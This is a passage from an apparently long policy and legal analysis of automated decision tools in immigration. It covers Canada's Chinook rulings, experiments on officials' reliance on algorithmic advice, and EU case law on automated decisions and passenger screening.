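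The exemption for sorting depends on a narrow idea of what affects a decision. IRCC assessed the sorting of visitor visa applications because it belongs to a model that also approves eligibility, but it did not have to assess the sorting of study permit applications, which is not part of such a model. Yet both kinds of sorting determine which officer gets a file. The Chinook spreadsheet influences which facts an officer notices first and how the officer explains a refusal, though it does not recommend an outcome either. IRCC has started assessing Chinook, so it seems to have accepted that the tool should be assessed.

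### The first challenges to Chinook

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review, but needs a judge's permission. The court expects only a low level of procedural fairness in visa cases, because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada. It also presumes that the officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. The court usually focuses on whether the decision was reasonable. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada defined a reasonable decision as one that follows a coherent chain of reasoning and fits the facts and the law.

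The department chose Abigail Ocran's case to test the law on Chinook. Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, had a place on a two-year business course in Calgary, and her uncle had offered to pay for everything. An officer in Shanghai refused her a study permit in December 2020. Ocran did not complain about Chinook, but government lawyers raised it because they wanted a ruling on whether the official record of a case is complete when IRCC has not kept the spreadsheet.

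In *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Justice Andrew Little of the Federal Court declined to answer the question about Chinook because Ocran and the government did not disagree about the record. Christian (2022) wrote in *Canada Study Permit Litigation* that the department had wanted judicial approval for Chinook, and "that approval never came".

Little upheld the refusal, although he found that the officer had wrongly counted Ocran's lack of foreign travel against her and had not explained why her study plan was unreasonable. He accepted the officer's finding that she lacked sufficient funds. Little calculated from the documents that the course and living costs would come to about C$58,000, while the uncle had only C$25,000 in cash and kept most of his savings in an investment account. The officer's notes do not contain this calculation. Little filled that gap in the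 reasons with his own reading of the file, assuming that the officer "must have considered" the cost.

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a lift installation business in Canada, brought the first direct challenge to Chinook. He argued that IRCC had used artificial intelligence to refuse his work permit, and that no such decision could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human judgement. In the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Henry Brown found that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had "assembled" some of the input, which contradicts IRCC's description of Chinook, but thought this was irrelevant. He said the court had to decide whether the result was reasonable, and that doing anything else would "elevate process over substance".

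Haghshenas would probably have lost under a stricter test too, because the officer's reasons showed some knowledge of his business plan. The officer had pointed out that Haghshenas forecast profits of more than C$540,000 in his first year without naming any potential clients, and that he had budgeted for an office but no warehouse.

An officer wrote that Afzal Raja, a restaurant owner, was not listed as a director of his Canadian company, but he was. The officer could easily have made that mistake by reading only an extract or by reading the document carelessly. In the Federal Court's *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Shirzad Ahmed called the error minor because Raja's papers still did not show what share of the company he owned. He also rejected the complaint about Chinook because Raja had no evidence that the tool had caused any unfairness in his case.

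Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude that a general objection to the software will fail, and that an applicant must connect the software to a specific error in the decision. This approach benefits applicants as well as the department, since someone refused for reasons that make no sense can win without knowing anything about the software. But it leaves the court dependent on reasons that the software may have supplied.

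### What standard wording reveals and hides

Two rulings from June 2023 show how stock wording can expose a poor decision. Farshid Safarian, an Iranian engineer, wanted to study for an MBA, after which his employer had promised him a higher position. The officer objected that his earlier degree was in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years and that the employer's letter did not mention a pay rise. In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court found these reasons "devoid of logic" because people often take an MBA after studying something else.

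Grammond noticed that most of the officer's notes were sentences that the court kept seeing in study permit cases and that seemed to come from Chinook. One described Safarian as "single, mobile, not well established", which is almost exactly what the officer in Shanghai had written about Ocran. Grammond asked whether he could tell that the officer had thought about the facts of the case, and did not object to stock wording as such.

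Five days later, in the Federal Court's *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), he ruled on the refusal of Kimia Khosravi's application. Khosravi had studied engineering and business, given up engineering to work in tourism as a tour guide, and planned to build a hotel on her family's land in Iran. The officer had called a diploma in hotel management redundant given her previous studies and work, which did not fit her record. Grammond inferred that the officer had picked out a few facts and ticked the boxes that matched them. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if such a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

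These applicants won because they had supplied specific facts that the stock sentences contradicted or did not address. In the case of a student named Shaikh, the Federal Court similarly found that the officer had directly contradicted the evidence and had not engaged with Shaikh's reasons for wanting to study in Canada.

Hengameh Rezvani Gilkolaei's application contained much less for an officer to overlook. Her study plan was so general that any Iranian who wanted to study in Canada could have written it, and neither she nor her employer described her job. The officer refused her in six stock sentences, only one of which meant much. Grammond said that the officer was entitled to "respond to boilerplate with boilerplate" and upheld the refusal in the Federal Court's *Rezvani Gilkolaei v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025).

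This is sensible as a ruling on the reasons, because the officer could have said little more. But an officer could have written the same six sentences after reading every page or after looking only at a row in a spreadsheet. The same problem arises when a stock sentence is true. Many students are single and have no children, so an officer can write this about them without reading their study plans. The court's method therefore gives more protection to people who file detailed applications, and the difference may partly reflect who could afford good advice.

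The outcome also depends on how much a judge will add to the officer's reasons. At Safarian's hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better argument, based on a similarity between Safarian's CV and his employer's letter. Grammond refused to consider it because the officer had not mentioned it. If Little had been equally strict in Ocran's case, he could not have relied on his own calculation of the costs, and the finding about her funds would have been much harder to defend. A court that fills the gaps in stock reasons may end up doing the review that the officer skipped.

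### The deleted spreadsheets

Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers tried to find out what the officer had seen. Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and she wanted a management degree to start again. The officer doubted that the course was a logical step and thought taking her son with her would weaken her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying there. Her lawyers filed an affidavit from Tao, 1,105 pages long with exhibits, and cross-examined the officer. They also argued that the record was incomplete without the Chinook spreadsheet, the working notes and the risk indicators.

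Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside in October 2024 because the officer had not explained why she disbelieved Mehrara's detailed plan or why travelling with one relative and leaving another behind made Mehrara less likely to return. He rejected the arguments about Chinook. He considered the working notes only passing thoughts, and the case file showed that there had been no risk indicators. The officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were, which makes it unlikely that they influenced her but also suggests that she might not have known how to treat a warning if one had appeared.

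Mehrara's lawyers could not have obtained the spreadsheet anyway, because IRCC deletes Chinook's output every day. Under *Raja*, applicants must show how the tool caused an error, but the department has destroyed the best evidence of what the tool displayed.

Battista answered that an applicant does not need the spreadsheet to win if the officer's reasons fail to deal with important evidence. He also answered that if a formal request for documents produces nothing, the court can consider the missing material when deciding whether the refusal is justified. He added that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", especially in cases with risk indicators. The first answer worked for Mehrara, who had submitted plenty of evidence that the officer ignored. It would do little for an applicant if a warning made the officer distrust them and the officer then gave a plausible stock reason without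 mentioning the warning.

The *Mehrara* ruling gives applicants little right to information about the technology. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an Administrative Law Matters commentary on the ruling, describes what they are entitled to know as "not much at all".

Without better records, arguments about whether officers read the files rely on weak evidence. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about a refusal whose reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anyone had properly reviewed it. But the timestamp could record when an officer saved a decision after reading the file. Mehrara's lawyers estimated how long the officer had spent on her case, and Battista dismissed the figure as based on untested assumptions. IRCC could provide better evidence by logging which documents each officer opened and for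 how long, and keeping the logs until the deadline for a legal challenge had passed.

### More disclosure and more automation since 2025

IRCC has made its reasons easier to obtain. Haghshenas had complained that his refusal letter came without the officer's notes, and Brown held that applicants had to ask for them. Since 29 July 2025, the department has sent the notes with most refusals of temporary visas and permits, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). It extended the practice to most permanent residence applications on 26 May 2026.

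Applicants can now compare the reasons with their evidence before they pay for a court case, which suits the Federal Court's approach. But the department may remove sensitive passages, and the policy does not guarantee access to the spreadsheet or the sorting label. Refused applicants told the Prince Albert Daily Herald that they often could not tell whether software had sorted their case.

Automation has also spread. Immigration News Canada reports that an impact assessment of 12 November 2025 covers a system for approving eligibility in routine study permit extensions, which were taking 162 days on average. Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services* reports that the department's first AI strategy envisages further use of machine learning to find simple, low-risk files, with officers still overseeing the results. Law360 Canada observes that the courts continue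 to uphold assisted processing as long as an officer remains responsible for the decision.

### A scientist with an electrician's duties

In the 2025 briefing for the minister, IRCC described its approach to generative AI as cautious and said that none of its AI tools could make or recommend a refusal. In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026) explains in an advice column that the refusal was based on her job duties. The refusal letter described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels.

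In the refusal letter, the department also acknowledged that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, according to a *Toronto Star* report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The letter's disclaimer said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. The newspaper believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

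Adé's lawyer thinks the software invented the duties. That is likely, but the letter alone does not prove it, because someone could have copied them from another person's file. Either way, the officer's check failed. An officer who compared the duties in the letter with those in the application would have seen the mistake immediately. The disclaimer shows only that the department believed or assumed that someone had made the comparison.

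No court appears to have ruled on Adé's refusal by December 2026. Under the approach in *Haghshenas*, a judge could ignore the use of AI and still set the decision aside because the reasons contradict the evidence. This approach works well for an error this obvious, but it would work much less well if a language model left out the one document that mattered, or wrote fluent reasons that mentioned the applicant's study plan when the officer had never read it. Judges caught the box-ticking in Khosravi's case because the stock sentences did not fit her circumstances. Generated reasons could fit an applicant's circumstances closely and give a judge no such clue.

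A refugee case from November 2026 shows that a court can also correct an invented statement without finding out where it came from. The Immigration and Refugee Board, a tribunal separate from IRCC, had taken away a man's refugee status because of a harassment conviction in Hungary. It relied on a supposed Federal Court quotation that harassment is a serious crime, which would bar him from protection. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Angus Grant found no such ruling existed and sent the case back. In court, nobody raised the use of AI. The board tells its members not to use AI in their decisions, and the man's own lawyer attributed the quotation to carelessness.

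## Experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

A judge who reviews a refused visa can seldom tell whether the officer checked the software's output. Researchers can study this more easily, by giving people cases whose correct answers are already known or by randomly choosing who sees a tool's output. No published experiment appears to have tested asylum caseworkers reviewing a tool's output on a claim. The nearest evidence comes from passport offices, courts, child protection teams, employers and one migration authority.

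### Passport officers and face-matching software

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office. No software advised these officers, so the results show how well they matched faces to photographs unaided. Students came to their desks with identity cards, and each card brought up a photograph on the officer's screen, showing either the student or someone else. Thirty officers had ten seconds for each photograph. They rejected 6% of the photographs that showed the student and accepted 14% of those that showed someone else.

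Those conditions made the task easier than it is in practice, because the photographs were only days old and the researchers had picked the impostors from a small group of students, whereas real impostors can look for a document whose owner resembles them. Real fraud is also rare. If one photograph in 400 were fraudulent, officers with these error rates would challenge about 28 honest people for every impostor they caught.

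The passport officers had spent more than eight years in the job on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79.2%, not significantly different from the general population's 81.3%. White and colleagues note that passport officers rarely learn whether a decision was right. Some officers scored 100%, so the researchers recommended choosing staff by testing them.

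A second study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), added the face recognition software. The Australian system compares an applicant's photograph with a large passport database and returns the most similar faces. An officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant, which would suggest that the applicant already holds a passport in another name. Participants in the study saw 180 lists of eight faces and had 18 seconds for each list. Half the lists contained a match.

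| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passport officers who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers. The software makes the job hard because it selects, from more than a million photographs, the faces most likely to confuse a person. White and colleagues estimated that human reviewers' errors could halve the accuracy such systems achieve in benchmark tests.

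The specialists did much better than the other groups because they picked the wrong face less often, though they missed as many matches. The study could not establish whether talent, training or feedback from colleagues explained their lead.

Unlike those two studies, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, an experiment from 2018, shows how a suggestion from software can affect people's judgment. Participants compared pairs of faces that already carried a label, for example "same" or "different", and were less accurate when the label was wrong. This is a simple form of automation bias, since the participants could see both faces and could have ignored the label.

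Border guards have since taken a related test with morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one passport. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* reports that guards who had a trusted live photograph for comparison were right 64.7% of the time. Face-comparison experts scored 72.6%, and guessing would have scored 50%. Seeing more morphs during the experiment helped only a little.

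### Separating automation bias from selective adherence

Most immigration decisions leave more room for an official's beliefs about the applicant than face matching does. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc designed their experiments to detect the effect of such beliefs. They first circulated the work as *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) and published an expanded version in 2023.

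Participants in the Netherlands had to decide on the employment of school teachers. They saw a prediction of how well the teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the later experiments, they also varied the ethnic background of the teacher who was predicted to perform poorly.

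Suppose half the participants follow an expert's poor prediction about a teacher from the Dutch majority. If 65% follow the same prediction when it comes from an algorithm, the researchers would count the increase as automation bias. If the figure instead rises to 65% when the teacher belongs to a negatively stereotyped minority, the increase is selective adherence. The researchers varied the source of the prediction and the teacher's background independently, so they could measure each effect separately and check whether prejudice had more influence when the advice came from an algorithm.

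| Experiment | Participants | Extra deference to the algorithm | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | Not found | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | Not found | Found, for human and algorithmic advice alike |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

The citizens in the second experiment were more likely to follow a poor prediction when it concerned a minority teacher. The effect was similar whether the prediction came from a person or a machine, so the algorithm did not create the bias, but it gave people a respectable reason to act on it.

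The civil servants did not show the same pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that considered nationality, and the government had resigned over it in January 2021. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal. Professional training or a wish to give an acceptable answer could also explain the difference. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade as officials forget it.

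The finding of no automation bias is also narrow, because it means only that people trusted the algorithm no more than a human expert. They may have trusted both too much, since the prediction contradicted the other evidence in either case. Too much trust in advice can lead an officer to wrongly refuse a visa, whether the advice comes from an algorithm or a colleague.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

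In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about particular tools. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. In experiments, they often follow bad predictions and reject good ones. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations of a tool's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The task is also contradictory,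 because an agency adopts a tool expecting it to predict better than its staff, then relies on those staff to notice when it is wrong.

If legislators believe that review will catch mistakes, they may approve a tool they would otherwise have rejected, and the frontline official takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

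Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing because they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to consult a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not make it accurate. The German government similarly calls a dialect report a mere indication of origin but continues to pay for the software.

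Green would keep human reviewers, but he wants agencies to publish evidence that a tool suits the decision and that the proposed form of review works, and to wait for public approval before using the tool. This proposal is the most persuasive part of the article because it would be sensible even if the experiments were evenly divided. The claim that review makes bad tools acceptable has less direct support. Green shows that officials cite human review when they defend a tool, but not how many tools they would have abandoned without it.

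### When reviewers improve on the tool

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against Green's pessimism. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in an American child protection agency, covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the chance that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years.

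The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than children in the control group, although the agency investigated the same share of families overall. The teams sent more investigators to children at greater risk of harm and fewer to children in better health, rather than simply investigating the children with the highest scores.

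The score came from past child welfare records, while the workers also knew what the latest caller had reported. Their written notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and left more time for what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The law did not allow a comparison group in which software made the decisions, so this estimate relies on statistical modelling. The results on racial disparities are also less certain, partly because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

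In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software sometimes showed call screeners an incorrect risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green cites this study but gives more weight to the many studies with contrary findings.

These results support the view that review works when the reviewer has information the tool lacks. They provide less evidence about feedback, because neither study isolated its effect. In the research on faces, training people by telling them whether each answer was right has improved their accuracy, but only modestly.

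### Professionals in recent field studies

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased system. The Commission's later summaries emphasise different results. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one, and that fair advice reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of their own prejudices.

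The two accounts are compatible, because people can follow both systems equally often and still rarely follow either. But their frequent overrides do not prove that they oversee the systems well, because careless overrides can add more errors than they correct.

Frequent agreement can be just as misleading, because a judge may agree with a recommendation without having needed it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial that compared a judge's decisions with and without such recommendations. The recommendations did not make decisions to impose cash bail more accurate.

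University admissions officers showed little sign of deferring to algorithmic scores either. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university that gave its officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which one supplied the score for each of 19,545 applications. The two models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, yet receiving the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

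That is reassuring for anyone whom an arbitrary model would have marked down, but officers who ignore the random part of a score may also be ignoring the useful part, and the experiment could not show whether these officers did. They also had essays and references to read, and the university did not use the score to sort or reject anyone. Those conditions applied less to a British visa officer with a red file and a target of 25 decisions a day.

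The one large trial with immigration staff concerns where refugees live once they have been allowed to stay. Between 2020 and 2023, the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration gave placement officers a recommended canton (region) for each of about 2,000 refugee cases. For half the cases, software chose the canton where the refugees' predicted job prospects were best. For the rest, it drew a canton in a way that imitated existing practice. Officers had the final say but did not know which kind of recommendation they had received (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*).

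When the employment model recommended a canton, the chance of placement there rose by about 88 percentage points, so officers must have followed nearly all of its recommendations. The recommendations also raised the share of months refugees spent in work over three years by 2.2 points from 22.3%, though this result is only just statistically significant. At the end of the three years, the share of cases with a working adult was 5.2 points higher than the 47.7% in the comparison group.

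Deferring to the recommendations did no harm in this trial because they were good, but the officers would probably have followed bad ones just as often. They could not tell the optimised recommendations from the others, since both looked official. The trial also had no group in which software placed refugees without an officer, so it does not show whether the officers helped in the few cases where they departed from the recommendations. An imperfect placement may leave a refugee out of work for months, which is far less serious than a mistaken deportation.

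### Tests of remedies

Having officials decide before they see a tool's output is the remedy with the best experimental support. For the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues recruited 150 adults in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave the wrong answer. Half the participants saw it before making a judgement and half afterwards, and those who saw it first were less accurate. Agudo and colleagues cite similar results from tasks about pretrial risk and nutrition, although in the nutrition study people who had answered first still followed some of the wrong advice.

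The participants were not officials. The advice in that first experiment was also always wrong, so the experiment could not show how much people lose by discounting good advice. The remedy suits some immigration tools better than others. A German official could interview an applicant and write down a view of their origin before opening the dialect report. But when software flags someone for possible removal, the caseworker knows about the flag as soon as the file arrives.

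The evidence on showing officials a tool's uncertainty is indirect. In one experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and learned that the program was right 68% of the time. According to *Man and machine*, participants changed their answers in only 7% of cases. The modest accuracy figure may have made them cautious, but having answered before they saw the prediction could explain the result equally well. The admissions trial does not settle the question, because its officers saw a score with no warning about how much it might vary.

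**Requiring reasons for acceptance.** Nobody appears to have tested directly whether public officials catch more errors when they must give reasons for accepting algorithmic advice. Earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests it might help, because people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. The Home Office could test this by requiring a random half of its enforcement caseworkers to justify acceptances as well as rejections, then comparing how many planted errors each half caught. Caseworkers could easily fall back on stock phrases, like those in Canadian refusals.

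White and colleagues proposed adding known matches to passport officers' lists but did not test the effect. Half the lists in their experiment contained a match, whereas by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day, the average in their study, would see a real fraud about once every seven working days. In laboratory studies, people detect a smaller share of false identities when these are rare. Planted matches would show how many an officer misses and could provide the feedback that the job lacks. Whether they would also keep officers attentive has not been tested in this setting.

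The trials with a control group in effect tested hiding the score, since some decisions were made without the tool. The results depended on the tool. Hiding the pretrial recommendations would not have made the American judge less accurate, but hiding the child protection score would have left more children injured. The Swiss trial hid only the origin of each recommendation. None of these studies tested hiding a triage grade from the person who decides the case, which is the change that would matter most for visa officers.

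In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), people answered questions on several subjects, and for some subjects they had to click an extra button to see a language model's answer. They consulted the model less often, with little effect on their accuracy, but their behaviour also changed on subjects without the extra button. These participants could choose whether to ask for help, whereas an official whose employer supplies a summary in place of a long transcript must do much more reading to avoid relying on the summary.

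### An official with targets, a supervisor and no feedback

The passport studies apply most directly to immigration work, because the participants were real officials doing a task that closely copied their own job. Conditions at work are probably worse than in the tests, because frauds are rarer and studies of face matching have found that accuracy falls under time pressure and during long sessions. The finding that years of experience did not help is especially relevant to asylum and visa staff, who seldom learn what happened to the people they refused.

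The child protection trial is harder to apply to immigration decisions. Its teams discussed each family together, chose whether to consult the score and knew things the score left out. Most immigration officers decide alone, and many must meet a daily target. They may also have little independent information, since a visa officer works from the same application form as the software. Asylum interviewers have more, because they hear the applicant speak at length.

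Supervision could make officials either more or less critical of a tool's advice. An official who has to explain a decision may examine the tool's output more carefully. But if the supervisor asks only about overrides, agreeing with the tool is safest. Such habits can become strong. In Hausman's study, American detention officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Few participants in laboratory experiments risk a poor appraisal for disagreeing with a computer, so the experiments may miss this pressure.

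Incentives also affect what people do with a prediction they believe. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would remain out of work. The agencies wanted caseworkers to put more effort into people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their expectations and behaviour, but not in the way the agencies had intended. A test of only whether they understood the predictions would not have detected this.

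Most experiments also last less than an hour, while an official may use the same tool for years. Lee and colleagues discuss a study which found that judges in Virginia relied less on sentencing scores over time. Officials under heavier pressure might come to rely on a tool more. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out ways to design experiments that could measure such changes.

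Immigration agencies could run these experiments themselves. The Swiss authority randomised its recommendations for three and a half years while its officers kept the final decision. Giving applicants deliberately false scores would be wrong, but the admissions trial avoided this by using two models of similar accuracy. A visa office could do the same with two versions of its risk grade and see whether applicants who happened to receive the harsher grade were refused more often.

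## European law on human involvement and traveller screening, 2018 to 2026

European data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone. Immigration authorities usually argue that this restriction does not apply to them because an official makes the final decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on EU law, made that argument harder to rely on. The court had already set detailed conditions for the automated screening of air passengers in 2022.

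### Article 22 and the official's signature

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if a contract with the person makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. An immigration authority can realistically use only the last exception, because an asylum seeker has no contract with the state and cannot freely refuse consent.

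The word "solely" left a gap, because an agency that requires an official to approve every output can argue that none of its decisions is solely automated, even if the official approves each one within seconds. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. To apply this test, a regulator has to find out how officials review outputs in practice, which agencies seldom record. The guidance also left it unclear whether a score calculated at an earlier stage counted as a decision, since it looked like mere preparation for someone else's.

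### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

The CJEU dealt with that doubt in a credit case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

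In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, in this case a credit score. The score met the second condition because software alone produced it. It met the third because the German court had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Such a score therefore counts as an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

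The judges worried that both companies could otherwise avoid giving an explanation. SCHUFA would say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen.

The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved (Verfassungsblog commentary, 2023). Calling a score advisory in an instruction manual is therefore a weak defence if staff nearly always follow it. However, the judges did not say how often staff must follow a score before it counts as a decision.

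### Applying the test to an immigration score

If a visa office gave 100 applicants its worst grade and officials refused 95 of them, the grade would probably count as a decision under the SCHUFA test. It probably would not if officials refused only 33.

But how often officials agree with a score does not show how much it influences them. In the first office, officials who had never seen the grade might have refused 90 of the same people, in which case the grade changed five outcomes. In the second, they might have refused only 15 without it, in which case 18 people were refused visas because of the grade. A court that looked only at how often officials followed the grade would restrict the less harmful tool. It could avoid this by asking for evidence of how officials decide the same files without the grade.

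An immigration department could also argue that the judgment does not cover it. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, but a department often both calculates and uses a score, so it has all the information an applicant might request. The argument has some merit, but the judges' definition of a decision does not depend on who calculates the score.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has already applied the judgment to government. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) answered a question about tax returns, but much of it covers any public body that selects people for checks. It treats any choice a system makes that has consequences for a person as a decision, so most disputes will be about whether the consequences are significant. The extra time and trouble of a light, routine check are normally not significant,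 and neither is a higher chance that a real mistake will come to light. A higher chance of serious consequences can be significant, as can effects that last or recur.

That distinction is hard to draw for visas. Closer scrutiny of an application may uncover a forged bank statement, or it may lead a suspicious official to refuse an honest applicant. A few extra questions would probably not be significant, but a delay of several months might be.

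Under the advice, the human must also act after the system's choice and before the person feels its effects. An official who opens a file weeks after software put it in a slow queue can still prevent a wrongful refusal, but cannot prevent the delay. The official must also know how the selection rule works and how it shapes the eventual decision. An official who sees only a colour does not know this, and German officials who receive percentages from dialect software without training on its limits probably do not either.

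If a score counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the agency needs a law authorising its use. A government can pass one, but the law must also satisfy the GDPR's general rules on fairness, accuracy and necessity. As safeguards, it must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. Applicants subject to such decisions also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which few people graded by immigration tools have received.

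### Air passengers and the five wrong matches in six

The other judgment concerned passenger name records, the data airlines collect when people book, including the itinerary, payment details, baggage and travelling companions. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send these records to national passenger information units, which may use them only against terrorism and serious crime. Software checks every passenger against databases of wanted people and criteria meant to pick out suspicious travel. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive in 2017.

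The CJEU (2022) upheld the directive only by reading strict limits into it, partly because of the number of false positives. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the automated matches found that at least five out of six people flagged had been matched wrongly.

This is also one of the few immigration or border systems in which reviewers demonstrably rejected most of what the software produced. The task probably makes errors easier to catch, because a reviewer can compare a passenger's details with the watch list entry, while a visa officer cannot look up whether an applicant will go home on time. The figure includes only the errors that reviewers caught, so it leaves out any innocent passengers they passed on to the police.

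The judges required units to fix their criteria in advance and aim them at people who could reasonably be suspected. The criteria must take account of facts both for and against a passenger. They must not disadvantage people because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, even indirectly through neutral wording. Units must also review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.

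The judges ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weights without human review. They reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, a reviewer cannot check the match and the passenger cannot contest it. It is less clear whether a unit could use a model that learns from past data once and then stays fixed. The wording of the ban may not cover such a model, since it does not rewrite its own criteria, but the judges' reasoning still applies because it can be just as hard to tell why the model flagged a passenger.

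A member of staff must then review each match individually, without relying on automation. The unit may pass on a match only if reasonable suspicion remains after the review. Member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria and require units to record the reviews. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The authorities need not tell passengers the criteria during the procedure, but passengers must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it.

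These rules are far stricter than a general statement that a human decides. The judges were interpreting a directive on crime, so the rules do not bind a visa office directly. Applicants can still cite them, because the judges based them partly on the rights to privacy and data protection, which apply whenever a state acts under EU law.

### The Dutch visa profiles

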